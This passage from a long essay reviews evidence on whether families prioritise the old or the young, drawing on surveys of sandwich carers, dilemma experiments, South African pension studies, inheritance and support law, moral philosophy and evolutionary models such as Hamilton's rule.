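| Household income of £20,000 or less | 32% | 43% | 64% |
| In fair or poor health | 22% | 28% | 42% |

The last column shows severe hardship, but caring for ageing parents doesn't account for all of it. Many of the people who provide the most care live with the person they look after, who may be a partner too ill to earn. *Sandwich care in the UK* reports that parents who cared for someone in the generation above tended to have professional or managerial jobs and to provide fewer hours of care, outside their own home, whereas those who cared for a disabled child or partner tended to have less education, lower incomes and long hours of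 care at home. Poverty can also come before caring, since a person without a well-paid job gives up less by staying at home with a sick relative.

American carers report similar strains. In the University of Michigan study, 36% of sandwich carers had financial difficulties, against 17% of people who cared only for a parent, and 44% reported substantial emotional difficulty, against 32%. The sandwich carers were ten years younger on average, and children cost money whether or not a grandparent is ill, so the financial gap doesn't measure what caring for the parent added. Sandwich carers were no more likely to miss work because of caring. In AARP's survey of nearly 7,000 carers of every kind, the journalist Barbara Rodriguez reports, nearly half had suffered major financial consequences, such as using up savings or going into debt.

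Some studies find no extra harm, or even a benefit. After adjusting for age, sex and hours of care, Miyawaki and Bouldin found that American sandwich carers generally had better mental health than other carers of the same age, and similar physical health. Xue and colleagues mention studies in China and Taiwan in which people caring for both grandchildren and older adults were more satisfied with life than people who cared for nobody. In Pew's 2021 survey, 48% of the sandwich generation were very satisfied with their family life, compared with 43% of other adults, but that result is about having parents and children, not caring for them.

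Giving to grown children may be good for the giver. *Millennials and Their Parents*, a review of research on middle-aged parents, cites a study in which those who gave their grown children more practical help had fewer depressive symptoms over time. The review links this to generativity, the satisfaction that people in midlife are thought to get from giving to the next generation. If that is right, some help to children is less of a burden on parents than one would expect from the hours it takes. But Wong and colleagues repeatedly found that healthier parents can do more for their children, so good health may be a cause of the help rather than a result of it.

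## Experiments and pension reforms: who is helped when the old and the young compete

Ordinary households seldom show whom they would help first, so psychologists have asked people what they would do in invented cases where only one person can be helped. Economists have studied what real families do when an old person suddenly gets much more money, but the extra money also makes it easier for families to avoid choosing whom to help.

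### Rescue from a burning house

In *Some neo-Darwinian decision rules for altruism*, Burnstein, Crandall and Kitayama (1994) asked people to choose whom to help, and varied the candidates' age, their kinship to the chooser and the danger they were in. Some choices involved saving a life, as in a house fire, and others doing a small favour, such as fetching something from a shop. Drawing on Hamilton's rule from evolutionary biology, the researchers expected people to favour relatives who could still pass on shared genes.

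Kinship counted for more when lives were at stake than when someone needed an everyday favour. In life-or-death situations, people favoured the young over the old, and women who could still have children over women past menopause. For everyday favours, they preferred to help the very young or the very old over those in between, and the sick over the healthy.

So the same man might save a child rather than a pensioner from a fire, but run an errand for the pensioner first. These choices are consistent, because the child has more years to lose in the fire and the pensioner probably finds the walk to the shop harder. Whether someone puts the old or the young first therefore depends on what is at stake.

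Most of this early research used Western participants. In *Choosing Your Mother or Your Spouse*, Wu, Cross and colleagues (2016) asked people in Taiwan and European Americans similar questions. Students imagined that they were 30, married and living apart from their parents. They came home to find the house on fire, with their mother and spouse asleep in separate rooms, and had time to save only one. Both would die without help, so their need was equal.

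The first of three studies included 443 Taiwanese and 598 American students, divided among several versions of the question. In the fire, 72.7% of the Taiwanese chose to save their mother, against 25% of the Americans. Other students were asked what people in their society would tell a married man to do, and they answered similarly, with 77.2% of the Taiwanese and 23.9% of the Americans choosing the mother. The students may have shared their society's values or given the answer they thought was expected.

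However, a choice between mother and spouse is a poor test of old against young, because a spouse usually belongs to the chooser's own generation. The choice can also depend on something other than age, such as whether the person can be replaced. *Mother or Wife?*, which used a resource-allocation task in Ghana and the United States, takes its title from African dilemma tales about a man who must choose between the two. A common answer is that he can find another wife but not another mother.

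Wu and colleagues' two later studies also asked about the chooser's own child. The first surveyed 88 Taiwanese and 137 American students. The second surveyed 121 married Taiwanese, whose average age was 41, and 103 married Americans, whose average age was 34. About half to two thirds of each group answered the life-or-death questions, and the rest answered the everyday ones.

| Share who chose the older person | Students, Taiwan | Students, US | Married, Taiwan | Married, US |
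|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother over spouse, house fire | 66.1% | 32.6% | 61.6% | 5.8% |
| Mother over own child, house fire | 48% | 3% | 21.9% | 1.5% |
| Stranger of 60 over stranger of 10, sinking boat | 1.8% | 3.3% | 9.6% | 5.8% |
| Mother over own child, small errand | 56% | 27% | 59.1% | 18.2% |
| Stranger of 60 over stranger of 10, asking for directions | 63% | 44% | 53.3% | 35.3% |

(The article's discussion gives 26.1% instead of 32.6% for the American students. That appears to be the figure for choosing their mother over a brother or sister.)

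Almost no Americans said they would let their child die to save their mother. Only one married American (1.5%) did. Taiwanese students were almost evenly divided, and 78% of married Taiwanese chose the child. Wu and colleagues call loyalty to parents a supreme value in Taiwan, which is a stronger claim than these answers support. Still, about one in five married Taiwanese chose their mother, a much larger share than in the United States.

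The Taiwanese students were more than twice as likely as the married adults to choose their mother over their child. This may be partly because the students had to imagine a child, whereas many of the married adults presumably had one. The mothers' ages may also matter, since the mother of a 40-year-old is often about 70 and has fewer years left than a student's mother. The researchers also recruited the two groups in different ways, which may explain some of the difference.

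The order of the questions is another weakness. Everyone chose between mother and spouse before choosing between mother and child. A man who had just chosen to save his mother might choose her again to be consistent, or he might feel he had done his duty to her and could now save his child. We don't know which way this biased the results, and Wu and colleagues recommend varying the order in future studies.

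They also tried to explain why Taiwanese and Americans chose differently between mother and spouse. Taiwanese participants felt closer to their mothers than Americans did and more obliged to help them. Both feelings helped to account for the difference in the life-or-death version, but only obligation did in the version about errands. Participants gave most of these ratings after choosing, so some may have adjusted their feelings to justify the choice. Reaction times are harder to adjust, and in the fire scenario Taiwanese students took about 26 seconds to choose their mother and 32 to choose their spouse, while Americans were quicker when they chose the spouse. This suggests that people find the choice their society expects easier to make, but it doesn't show that they would make it in a real fire.

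### Strangers in front of a car

By far the largest set of choices between old and young comes from *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018). Its website showed visitors a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and asked whom the car should spare. It collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The accidents varied in nine ways, including the number, age, sex and social status of the people involved, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

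Younger characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than older ones, other things being equal. If every such accident required a choice between a younger group and an older one, visitors spared the younger group about three times in four. Only the preferences for humans over pets and for saving more lives were comparably strong.

Awad and colleagues then grouped 130 countries by their patterns of answers. The preference for the young was much weaker, though not reversed, in what they called the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. It was stronger in the Southern cluster, which consists of Latin American countries and places with French influence. Awad told MIT News that people everywhere shared the main preferences to some degree.

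The preference for the young was also weaker in collectivist countries, which Awad and colleagues link to those cultures' respect for older people. This is a correlation between countries, so it can't show that individuals who respect older people more are more likely to spare them.

Among the 492,921 visitors who filled in a survey about themselves, the preference for the young varied little with the visitor's own age. Neither age nor sex, education, income, politics or religion changed any of the nine preferences by more than about 0.1, on the scale on which the preference for the young was 0.49. But visitors chose to take part, and older people who play an online game about self-driving cars may not be typical of their age group.

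The results for the Eastern cluster can be consistent with Wu and colleagues' finding that nearly all Taiwanese would save a 10-year-old stranger before a 60-year-old, because the questions were different. The two strangers in the sinking boat differ only in age, while visitors to the website might also have considered who was crossing illegally or whether the car should swerve. A preference for saving the young can be weaker than in other countries and still decide nearly every case where the people differ only in age.

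We also can't infer from choices about strangers what people would do for their own families. About 98% of the Taiwanese students saved the younger stranger, but only 52% saved their own child before their mother. People who owe nothing to either stranger can compare the years each has left, but they owe their mother gratitude and have a lifetime of memories with her. She is also the child's grandmother and may well want the child saved first, so someone who saves the child may be doing what she would have asked.

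Awad and colleagues did not vary the visitor's relationship to the characters, but they mention that in their earlier research, on Americans only, such relationships had no strong effect on moral preferences. That is compatible with the Taiwanese results, because Americans choose the younger person whether the two are relatives or strangers, so kinship is less likely to change their answer. A visitor to the website is also deciding what a car should do, and many people who would save their own mother wouldn't want a stranger's car to kill a child to save her.

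### Do grandparents' pensions reach grandchildren?

In the early 1990s South Africa gave Black pensioners the benefits White pensioners had long received. Women qualified at 60 and men at 65, unless they had too much income of their own. By 1993 the pension was 370 rand a month, about twice the median income per person in rural areas. More than a quarter of Black children under five lived with someone who received it.

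Households with a pensioner tend to be poorer, so researchers can't simply compare these children with others. *Pension Income and the Well being of Children and Grandchildren* (2024) describes the usual solution, which is to compare households where a woman has just reached pension age with households where a woman is slightly too young. If the families are otherwise alike, the pension should explain any difference between their children.

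Duflo (2003), in *Grandmothers and Granddaughters*, used a national survey from late 1993 that recorded the height and weight of young children. She began with weight for height, which responds quickly to food and illness. Girls living with a woman of pension age scored 0.61 standard deviations higher than the comparison predicts they would have without a pension. Reaching the qualifying age raised the chance that a woman in the household drew the pension by only about 51 percentage points, so the effect of receiving the pension would be about twice as large, at 1.19 standard deviations.

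She then checked the result with height, which reflects a child's whole history of nutrition. Older children had lived for years before their grandparents' pensions grew, while the youngest had benefited all their lives. If pensions improved nutrition, the youngest children in pensioners' homes should have caught up more with others their age than the older children had. The table gives both sets of estimates in standard deviations, with standard errors in brackets. As a rough guide, an estimate should be about twice its standard error before we rule out chance.

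| Who receives the pension | Girls, weight for height | Girls, height for age | Boys, weight for height | Boys, height for age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman | 1.19 (0.41) | 1.16 (0.56) | 0.58 (0.53) | 0.28 (0.47) |
| A man | −0.10 (0.74) | −0.07 (0.95) | −0.69 (0.91) | −0.47 (0.71) |

South African girls were on average 1.20 standard deviations shorter than American children, so a grandmother's pension would have closed nearly the whole gap. The effect on weight seemed concentrated among girls whose maternal grandmother had reached pension age.

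Duflo concludes that men's pensions had no such effect, but the data are too limited to support this firmly. Only 286 of the children lived with a man of pension age, against 816 who lived with a woman of that age, and the standard errors for men are so large that their pensions could have helped girls as much as women's did. Duflo describes the effects of men's and women's eligibility on girls' weight as statistically different, but the test gave a p-value of 0.11, which most researchers wouldn't count as statistically significant.

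Families might also have changed who lived together because of the pension. If parents sent their healthier daughters to live with a grandmother once she had a pension, these girls would look better fed even if she spent none of it on feeding them. Duflo therefore repeated the height comparison using children who had a living grandparent of about pension age, wherever the grandparent lived. The estimate for girls with such a grandmother was still positive, at 0.40, but significant only at the 15% level. Part of the drop is expected, because fewer than half of the children with an old grandparent lived with a pensioner.

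Later evidence is less clear. In *The effect of old age pensions on child deprivation*, Van Biljon (2017) used four rounds of a panel survey to compare the same people before and after a pension arrived, which removes any permanent difference between families. She found some sign that women favoured girls and men favoured boys, but the effect on children's weight for height depended on how she set up the analysis. Her results on weight therefore don't fully support her conclusion that women's pensions reduce child deprivation.

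She also reviews a 2006 study of schooling by the economist Eric Edmonds. Boys who lived with a man of pension age worked less and completed more school, and girls benefited too, but less. Women's pensions had no effect on schooling. Grandfathers and grandmothers may each help in ways that only some of the studies measure, so it would be wrong to say that only grandmothers share their pensions.

Some pension money probably did reach grandchildren in South Africa, as it seems to have done in Brazil. But a grandmother who feeds her granddaughter from a pension isn't necessarily putting the girl before herself. The average Black household in the survey had an income of 149 rand per person a month, so a pension of 370 rand could pay for everything she had consumed before and leave more than half over. She may never have had to choose between the girl and herself. Duflo says her results can't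 show that grandmothers have a stronger inherent preference for children.

### Do adult children give less when a parent gets a pension?

We can use the same reform to study upward giving. Surveys had already linked social security to smaller gifts from children, but parents who receive benefits differ from other parents in many ways. A large increase in pensions allows a better comparison because it changes the parents' income without changing anything about their children.

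Jensen (2004), in *Do private transfers 'displace' the benefits of public transfers?*, used data from the years when the pension expanded and found that for each extra rand of pension, children living away from home sent their parents 0.25 to 0.30 rand less. A mother who began to get a pension of 370 rand would receive 93 to 111 rand less from her children, and still be about 260 to 280 rand better off.

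This indicates that some adult children were responding to their parents' need rather than sending a fixed amount. It is weaker evidence about whether they put their own children first, because Jensen's estimate doesn't show how they used the money they stopped sending. A son who now sends his mother 100 rand less may spend it on school shoes, on his wife or on beer. Most of the pension stayed with the parents, but that doesn't prove great devotion, since children who sent their mother nothing before the reform had no support to withdraw.

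The timing is also a potential problem, because the pension grew as apartheid was ending, when migrants' jobs and earnings may have changed for other reasons. *Testing the relationship between public and private transfers* covers a later period, using three rounds of the panel survey and the jump in pension receipt at the qualifying age. Its design has different weaknesses, but it also finds that pensions displace private support, though less for women than for men.

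Some of the benefit went to the generation in the middle. In *Public Policy and Extended Families*, Bertrand, Miller and Mullainathan compared three-generation households with elders of different ages. They found that men of prime working age worked sharply less once an elder reached pension age, and that the drop was smaller in larger families. If these men were living on their mothers' pensions, money meant for the old was supporting healthy adults as well as children.

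Jensen, however, found no significant change in how much people worked. Ardington et al., in *Labor Supply Responses to Large Social Transfers*, suggest that a pension might even help people find jobs, because pensioners can look after small children while younger adults look for work elsewhere. A survey taken in the grandmother's house would then count the son who stayed behind without a job but miss the daughter who had left for one in the city, making it look as if the pension had discouraged work. The daughter's absence would also hide part of what the grandmother gives, since she now provides child care as well as money.

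A new pension gives a family more to share, so its effects show only who benefits from the extra money. Cutting a pension would be a harder test because the family would have to decide whose food or medicine to give up, though it would probably try to spread the loss. So far, studies have tested the choice between a parent's life and a child's only with hypothetical fires, where the answers have no real consequences.

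## Law and moral teaching on whether parents or children come first

Legislators, judges and moral teachers have had to decide what a real person owes when a parent and a child both have a claim. People have to live with these decisions, unlike their answers to a question about an imaginary fire. The resulting rules show what a society prescribes rather than what its members do. Rules about parents are especially hard to interpret, because people sometimes make a rule only when hardly anyone would otherwise do what it requires.

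### Who inherits when there is no will

Most legal systems have default rules for who inherits when someone dies without a will. The choice between parents and children arises only when someone dies before their own parents, which is fairly rare, but the rules for these cases show how lawmakers rank the two.

The Uniform Probate Code, a model law that US states can adopt, gives everything left after the surviving spouse's share to the dead person's descendants (*Share of Heirs Other Than Surviving Spouse*, section 2-103, 2015). Parents inherit only if no descendant survives, so a single grandchild excludes both parents, however poor they are. Hawaii's statute, *Share of Heirs Other Than Surviving Spouse Or Reciprocal Beneficiary*, also includes a proviso about parents who deserted a child who then died as a minor.

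China's Civil Code, as translated by China Justice Observer, puts the spouse, children and parents together in the first rank of heirs. Brothers, sisters and grandparents come after them, in the second rank. Heirs of the same rank generally take equal shares. The same order already appears in China Daily's *Law of Succession of the People's Republic of China* (2015), a translation of the 1985 statute. Under that statute, stepchildren counted as children if they had supported the dead person or the dead person had supported them.

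Islamic inheritance law sets fixed shares. If the dead person leaves children, each parent receives a sixth, and each son receives twice as much as each daughter from what remains. In the Quranic verse that sets these shares, the reason given for not leaving the division to the family is that people don't know whether their parents or their children benefit them more.

Suppose an unmarried man dies leaving 120 units, two living parents, and either two sons or one.

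| Rule | Two sons: parents together | Two sons: each son | One son: parents together | One son: the son |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Probate Code | 0 | 60 | 0 | 120 |
| Chinese Civil Code | 60 | 30 | 80 | 40 |
| Islamic shares | 40 | 40 | 40 | 80 |

With one son and two surviving parents, the Chinese rule gives the parents two thirds of the estate because it divides the estate equally among the heirs. The parents' shares under the Islamic rules don't change with the number of sons, so a man with five sons would leave each parent more than each son (20 units against 16). But neither system excludes children when there are surviving parents, as the American code excludes parents when there are surviving children.

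A default inheritance rule usually aims at what most people would have wanted, so the American rule doesn't show that lawmakers there care less about old people. A man whose mother has a pension can reasonably want everything to go to his daughter. Where old people live on what their children give them, a son's death takes away his mother's income, and her share of his estate partly replaces it. The American rule also applies regardless of need. If a man leaves a rich adult son and a destitute mother, the son excludes her, even though the man might have hated that outcome. Rules about support deal with need directly.

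### The duty to support

Nearly every legal system obliges parents to support their minor children. Duties towards parents are less common and usually conditional. China's Civil Code imposes both duties, but parents can claim support from a grown child only if they are unable to work or in financial difficulty, conditions that minor children don't have to prove.

The German Civil Code is unusually explicit about who comes first when someone can't pay maintenance to everyone entitled to it. Minor children rank highest, and parents rank below spouses, grown children and even grandchildren. The ranking matters only then, so it is strictly a rule about priority. Small children's helplessness explains why minors come first, but not why a needy adult daughter ranks above a needy mother.

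Enforcement also favors children over parents. American agencies routinely collect child support, often directly from wages or tax refunds. Around half of the states also require adults to support a destitute parent, but courts seldom apply these laws. In a 2012 case that alarmed many families, a Pennsylvania court held a man liable for his mother's nursing-home bill of about $93,000. Singapore takes the duty more seriously. Since the 1990s, elderly parents there have been able to claim maintenance from their children through a special tribunal.

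But how often courts enforce a duty is a poor measure of how much people value it. Child-support claims usually arise when parents live apart, and are brought by the other parent or a state agency. An elderly parent may have to sue their own child, and many would rather go without the money. Pensions and public health insurance also mean that fewer parents are poor enough to have a claim. Germany's ranking is better evidence than the number of lawsuits because it doesn't depend on who is willing to sue.

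### Aristotle and Paul

In Book 8 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that parents love their children more than their children love them, and he gives three reasons. Parents know better which children are theirs than children know who their parents are. Children belong to their parents as a tooth or a hair belongs to the person who grew it, but parents don't belong to their children in the same way. And parents love their children from birth, while children can love their parents only after they have developed some understanding. For these reasons, he adds, mothers typically love their children more than fathers do.

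Aristotle compares children's love for their parents to people's love for the gods. Children owe their parents their existence, food and education, which are the greatest benefits anyone has given them. Although he thinks parents love their children more than their children love them, he argues in the next book that we should provide food for our parents before anyone else, because we owe them our own nourishment.

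The apostle Paul seems to disagree, writing in 2 Corinthians 12:14 that children ought not to save up for their parents, but parents for their children. He was explaining why he wouldn't take money from a church he regarded as his child, so he was appealing to a custom he expected his readers to accept. The verse is good evidence that people thought of saving as something parents do for children, but it doesn't address urgent needs, such as a famine or a mother who can't pay for a doctor.

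### Aquinas on love, saving and emergencies

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, had to reconcile Aristotle and Paul with the commandment to honour one's parents. In *Whether a man ought, out of charity, to love his children more*, an article of his *Summa Theologica* (online at CCEL, a library of Christian texts), he answers that it depends on how we rank the people we love. If we rank them by how good they are in themselves, a man should love his father more, because his father is the source of his existence and in that respect resembles God. But he loves his children more if the ranking is by closeness to him, because they are part of him.

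Aquinas relies on Aristotle for the claim about closeness, but Aristotle compares a father's love for his son with the son's love for his father. Aquinas compares a man's love for his son with the same man's love for his own father. The argument that a father's love is stronger because it began earlier doesn't work for this second comparison, since a man of 40 has loved his father for most of his life and his five-year-old son for only five years. Aquinas also quotes the biblical advice not to forsake an old friend for a new one, which in this man's case would favour the father.

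The argument about belonging does survive. A man can feel that his son came from him, and he can't feel that about his father.

Aquinas then says that parents are owed honour and children are owed care, which is how he explains Paul's remark about saving. In the article on piety in *The Summa Theologica* (1947 edition), he argues that a father must support his son for the whole of his life, and so must save for him. A son must support his father if the father falls ill or becomes poor, but he needn't save in advance, because children naturally succeed their parents, not the reverse.

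The rules so far mostly favour the young, but in an emergency they favour parents. Aquinas holds that when there is real necessity, a child must provide for parents before everyone else. In CCEL's *Whether we ought to do good to those rather who are more*, an article on how far closeness should decide whom we help, he says more bluntly that in extreme urgency a man may abandon his children rather than his parents, whom he may never abandon because of what they have given him.

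A farmer could obey all of this if he spent twenty years saving to buy his son some land and then, in a famine, gave the last loaf to his mother. Nearly everything he gives over his lifetime goes to his son, yet his mother comes first in the famine. The couple who cancelled summer camp to keep buying a grandmother's medicine made a similar choice, which Aquinas would have approved of.

The farmer owes his mother something for past benefits, but he also brought his son into the world, so he is responsible for the boy's being hungry at all. Aquinas doesn't weigh that responsibility against the debt. He does accept that need can outweigh closeness, since a man should sometimes help a stranger in extreme need before a father who can wait. If one person is closer and the other needier, Aquinas thinks no general rule can decide between them. His ruling for emergencies therefore seems to apply when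 parent and child are in equal danger, which rarely happens in ordinary households.

### The man who would bury his son

The best-known story in favour of putting parents first comes from Guō Jūjìng's *The Twenty-Four Filial Exemplars*, a Chinese collection of the Yuan dynasty (1271–1368). Guo Ju is poor, and his mother sometimes shares her food with his three-year-old son. He tells his wife that they can't provide for his mother as it is, and proposes to bury the child. After digging three feet down, he finds a cauldron of gold with an inscription forbidding anyone else to take it, so the child is spared.

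*Selections from The Twenty‑four Exemplars of Filial Piety (2000)* describes the collection as a popular tract that circulated widely in many editions from the Yuan dynasty to the Qing, which ended in 1912.

Guo Ju's reasoning is clearer in other versions of the story. *「郭巨埋兒」에 관한 褒貶 兩論 一考* (2024), a Korean article on how he has been praised and blamed in China, gives a version in which he argues that the couple can have another baby but can't bring his mother back to life. The African dilemma tales about a mother and a wife use the same reasoning.

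Guo Ju's argument has some force, and it even applies to a choice between two people of the same age. But it favors saving whoever is harder to replace, and that need not be a parent. The Greek historian Herodotus tells of a Persian woman whom the king allowed to save one condemned relative. She chose her brother over her husband and children because her parents were dead and she could never have another brother. A couple too old to have more children couldn't use Guo Ju's argument. And a second son would take the first son's place without being the same person, just as a stepmother might take the mother's place.

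According to the same article, Chinese critics made four objections to Guo Ju: being a good son means respecting a parent's wishes rather than providing food; he had set duty to his mother against love for his child; having no male heir is the worst offence against filial piety; and he may not have been sincere.

Two of these objections defend the boy by appealing to filial piety. The first is that the grandmother was giving the boy her own food, so she evidently wanted him to eat, and killing him to honour her made little sense. The second is that the family line and the rites for its ancestors depended on an heir. On that view, a son can fulfil part of his duty to his parents only by raising children of his own.

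Guo Ju's story is also unusual because it is the only one of the 24 in which someone proposes to kill a child for a parent's sake. In the others, the children mostly give up their own comfort, health or careers. A boy of eight lets mosquitoes feed on him so that they will leave his parents alone, and a magistrate resigns and tastes his sick father's dung to learn whether his father will recover. The usual lesson is that parents come before oneself. The stories rarely address whether parents also come before one's children.

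### Glückel's birds

Glückel of Hameln, a Jewish merchant and widow in northern Germany, told a story with the opposite moral in the memoirs she began for her children around 1690. A father bird has to carry his three chicks across a stormy sea, one at a time. Partway over, he asks the first whether it will do as much for him when he is old. It promises to, and he calls it a liar and drops it into the water. The second makes the same promise and drowns too. The third admits that it ought to repay him but won't promise to. Instead, it promises to do for its own young what he has done for it, and he carries it safely to shore.

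Glückel introduces the story by remarking that children would soon tire of doing as much for their parents as parents do for them. The third chick predicts how it will behave without denying that it has a debt, and the father values its honesty. The story works only if the audience also finds the other chicks' promises hard to believe.

The father learns little from the promises about what a chick would have done later, because a chick hanging over the sea will agree to anything. It is also strange that the father drowns two of his children in the tale that praises caring for the young, while everyone survives in the tale that praises caring for the old. Glückel's own life didn't quite follow her story. She dreaded depending on her children, but after her second husband went bankrupt and died, she spent her last years in the home of a daughter who looked after her well.

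### Are duties commanded where inclination is weak?

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759; Econlib edition), Adam Smith argues that parental tenderness is much stronger than filial piety in most people, and perhaps in everyone. Children need their parents' care to survive, but parents seldom need their children's. Moralists therefore try to restrain parents' fondness and encourage children's. The Ten Commandments include an order to honour one's father and mother but none to love one's children because, in Smith's view, parents already do so by nature.

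Smith also noticed that people are seldom accused of pretending to love their children more than they do, but are sometimes suspected of faking devotion to their parents. Guo Ju's critics suspected him of this. People usually fake a feeling when others expect it and they don't have enough of it, so these suspicions support Smith's view a little.

In a later passage of Econlib's text, Smith writes that affection is really habitual sympathy, which grows between people who live together. He thought that a father feels less for a son who grew up elsewhere, and that blood alone creates a bond only in tragedies and romances. But habit can't explain why people put their children ahead of their parents, since most have lived with both for many years. To explain that, he has to appeal to nature's purposes and to the thought that we can hope for everything from a child and very little from an old man.

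*Lack of duty of filial love in the Ten Commandments*, a short teaching exercise, gives the argument in evolutionary terms. Natural selection gave parents an instinct to care for their helpless babies, but there was no similar need for an instinct to care for parents. This may explain why the inclination to care for parents is weak, but not why anyone would command it. Most people also feel very little for a stranger's relatives, and no commandment tells them to care for those relatives. Somebody also has to want the duty performed, such as old people who can no longer work, or neighbours who would otherwise have to feed them.

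Child support law looks like a serious objection to the idea that people command only what nature leaves undone. The law almost everywhere requires parents to feed their children, and this duty is enforced far more than children's duty to their parents. Smith could reasonably answer that courts mostly enforce child support against parents who don't live with the child, whose affection he would expect to be weakest. Parents who live with their children give them a great deal of money and unpaid work without a court order.

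It would be circular to infer from a rule that an inclination is weak and then use the same rule to confirm Smith's theory. We need separate evidence of what people are inclined to do, preferably from a place where the rule strongly favors parents. Taiwan is the best case so far. Its families give more to the young than to the old, even though they support the old generously, and most married Taiwanese said they would save their child from a fire before their mother. Students there split almost evenly, which fits Smith's theory less well.

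The other explanation for filial rules is that old people made them. Elders as powerful as the South Indian landholders whom Caldwell and colleagues described would have demanded respect whether or not their sons were fond of them. Smith's theory can explain a rule that sons must feed a hungry father, but it explains rules about deference less well. The Chinese stories include many examples of deference, some of which do nothing to keep a parent alive. In one, a man over seventy puts on colourful clothes and plays like a child to amuse his parents. In another, a man hurries to his mother's grave whenever it thunders, because she used to be afraid of thunder. Weak inclination is probably part of the reason for filial rules, but elders' interests and a religious regard for ancestors must account for some of what the rules require.

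### Do strong filial rules count against a downward preference?

Aristotle and Aquinas both thought that parents naturally love their children more than children love their parents, yet both held that parents come first when food is short or danger is extreme. Confucian teaching on duty to parents therefore does not necessarily refute the idea that people naturally put children first.

The Chinese stories are harder to interpret. A verse about a six-year-old who hides oranges in his sleeves for his mother describes filial duty as inborn, contrary to Smith's view. Another verse in the same book presents its hero as a caution to every son and nephew, which would usually be unnecessary if filial duty came naturally.

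Guo Ju's story makes sense as praise only if its audience expects a father to love his son and to be strongly tempted to spare him. But we can't tell from the story whether most fathers would have given in to that temptation. Similarly, a tale about a man who burns his house to keep his mother warm would show that people value their houses, but not that they value them more than their mothers.

The rules would count against a natural preference for descendants if people still put parents first when no elder controlled the land, no neighbour was watching and the child's need was just as great. Legal codes and moral tales can't show whether people would do this. The comparison between countries does suggest that teaching can change whom people put first. Married Taiwanese were much more willing than married Americans to save their mother before their child, and centuries of stories about filial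 sons probably had something to do with it.

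## Why care runs to the young: evolutionary and economic models

Adam Smith thought nature had made parents fonder of their children than children are of their parents, because children need their parents to survive and parents seldom need their children. Biologists and economists have since tried to derive the direction of care from explicit assumptions. Biologists ask which inclinations would spread over many generations, while economists mostly take people's inclinations as given and ask how people with those inclinations would act. The two kinds of model are often compatible, since a mother can have evolved to love her son and still hope that he will support her in old age.

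### Hamilton's rule and reproductive value

In the 1960s the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours helping a relative at one's own expense. As *The inclusive fitness controversy* states his rule, a trait spreads if and only if

rb − c > 0

Here c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient, and r is how closely the two are related. A woman gets half her genes from her mother and passes half to her daughter, so r is one half for both. If a gift would help either of them equally, relatedness gives her no reason to prefer one over the other.

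The preference for the young comes from how biologists measure the good. Saving a life counts only for what that life will add to later generations, which is the person's reproductive value. A girl of 10 has all her childbearing ahead of her and a woman of 65 has none. *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory* (2013) writes the extended rule as

rBv_r − Cv_a > 0

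where v_r is the reproductive value of the recipient and v_a that of the giver.

Suppose a woman of 40 can make one gift of food. Giving it would raise the recipient's chance of surviving the year by 10 percentage points and lower her own by 2. All the figures here are invented, and reproductive value is scaled so that a newborn's is 1.

| Recipient | Relatedness | Gain in survival | What the survivor adds | Benefit on the giver's side of the rule |
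|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter aged 10 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.075 |
| Mother aged 65, who helps nobody | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Mother aged 65, who feeds the giver's baby son | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.010 |

If the giver's own reproductive value is 0.4, the gift reduces her fitness by 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008. The fitness benefit of feeding her daughter is more than nine times that loss, while feeding a mother who helps nobody has no fitness benefit.

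The mother in the last row will have no more children either, but while she lives, the food she provides raises the baby's chance of survival by 20 percentage points. (The one half in that row is the giver's relatedness to her son.) Feeding this grandmother just passes the test, but only because the upward gift indirectly helps feed the baby.

Under Hamilton's rule, the young don't always come first, because need can change the ranking. If the daughter is already well fed and the food would raise her chance of survival by only one percentage point, the benefit falls to 0.0075. The food is then still worth giving to the grandmother, but not to the daughter.

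Reproductive value usually peaks around the start of adulthood, because a baby may die before having children. For an equal gain in survival, Hamilton's rule therefore favours a girl of 15 over her newborn brother. Babies get so much care because they die without it, which makes b, the benefit to the recipient, very large.

The giver's age matters too. An old man has little reproductive value left to lose, so according to *Natural selection. VII*, selection may favour his sacrifice for even a distant young relative.

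Ants show that the direction of care depends on reproductive value rather than age itself. Iannuzzi, Narboux-Nême and colleagues (2024) explain in *Stay social, stay young* that in colonies with one queen, only she reproduces, and the sterile workers can keep the colony going only by helping her. She is normally their mother, so in these colonies the young look after the old.

Researchers have tested the basic rule in a few animals. *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* measured all three terms in a small bird that sometimes helps to feed a relative's chicks. Helping cut the helper's survival by 23 percentage points, a loss of 0.029 in the study's units of genetic contribution. Multiplying the study's figures for the brood gives a gain of about 0.047, even though the helpers' average relatedness to the chicks was only 0.16. This result supports the rule, but it doesn't show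 how a bird would choose between its parent and its chick.

Biologists still argue about what Hamilton's rule explains. In its most general form, it is so abstract that it covers every case of natural selection, including cases with no family ties. The rule also becomes more complicated when equal amounts of help don't bring equal benefits, as when a starving child's first meal saves her life and her fifth does little. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) adds terms for such cases. These cases matter more for the family in the table than the general dispute does, because who should get the next meal may depend on what each person has already eaten.

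### Lee's transfer theory of ageing

Hamilton also proposed a theory of ageing. A mutation that kills people at a certain age spreads more easily if they would have had few children after that age, because their deaths remove little from the next generation. Women usually live long past menopause, although the theory implies that they should die soon after it, because natural selection should no longer remove such mutations.

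In 2003 Ronald Lee, of the National Transfer Accounts, proposed that survival depends on the help people have still to give as well as the children they have still to bear. He published the theory as *Rethinking the evolutionary theory of aging* (2003). Lee (2014), in *Intergenerational Transfers, Social Arrangements, Life Histories, and the Elderly*, explains it with two quantities. F(a) is the share of lifetime childbearing that remains at age a, and T(a) is the share of lifetime net transfers to others that remains. If w is the weight on transfers, then

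strength of selection against dying at age a ∝ (1 − w)F(a) + wT(a)

F stays at 1 until sexual maturity, then falls to 0 by the time childbearing ends. T starts at 0 because an average newborn will receive as much as she gives over her whole life. It rises as she grows up because she has less food left to receive from others. Among hunter-gatherers, it peaks at around 18 or 20, when nearly all her remaining transfers will be to others, and then declines until death.

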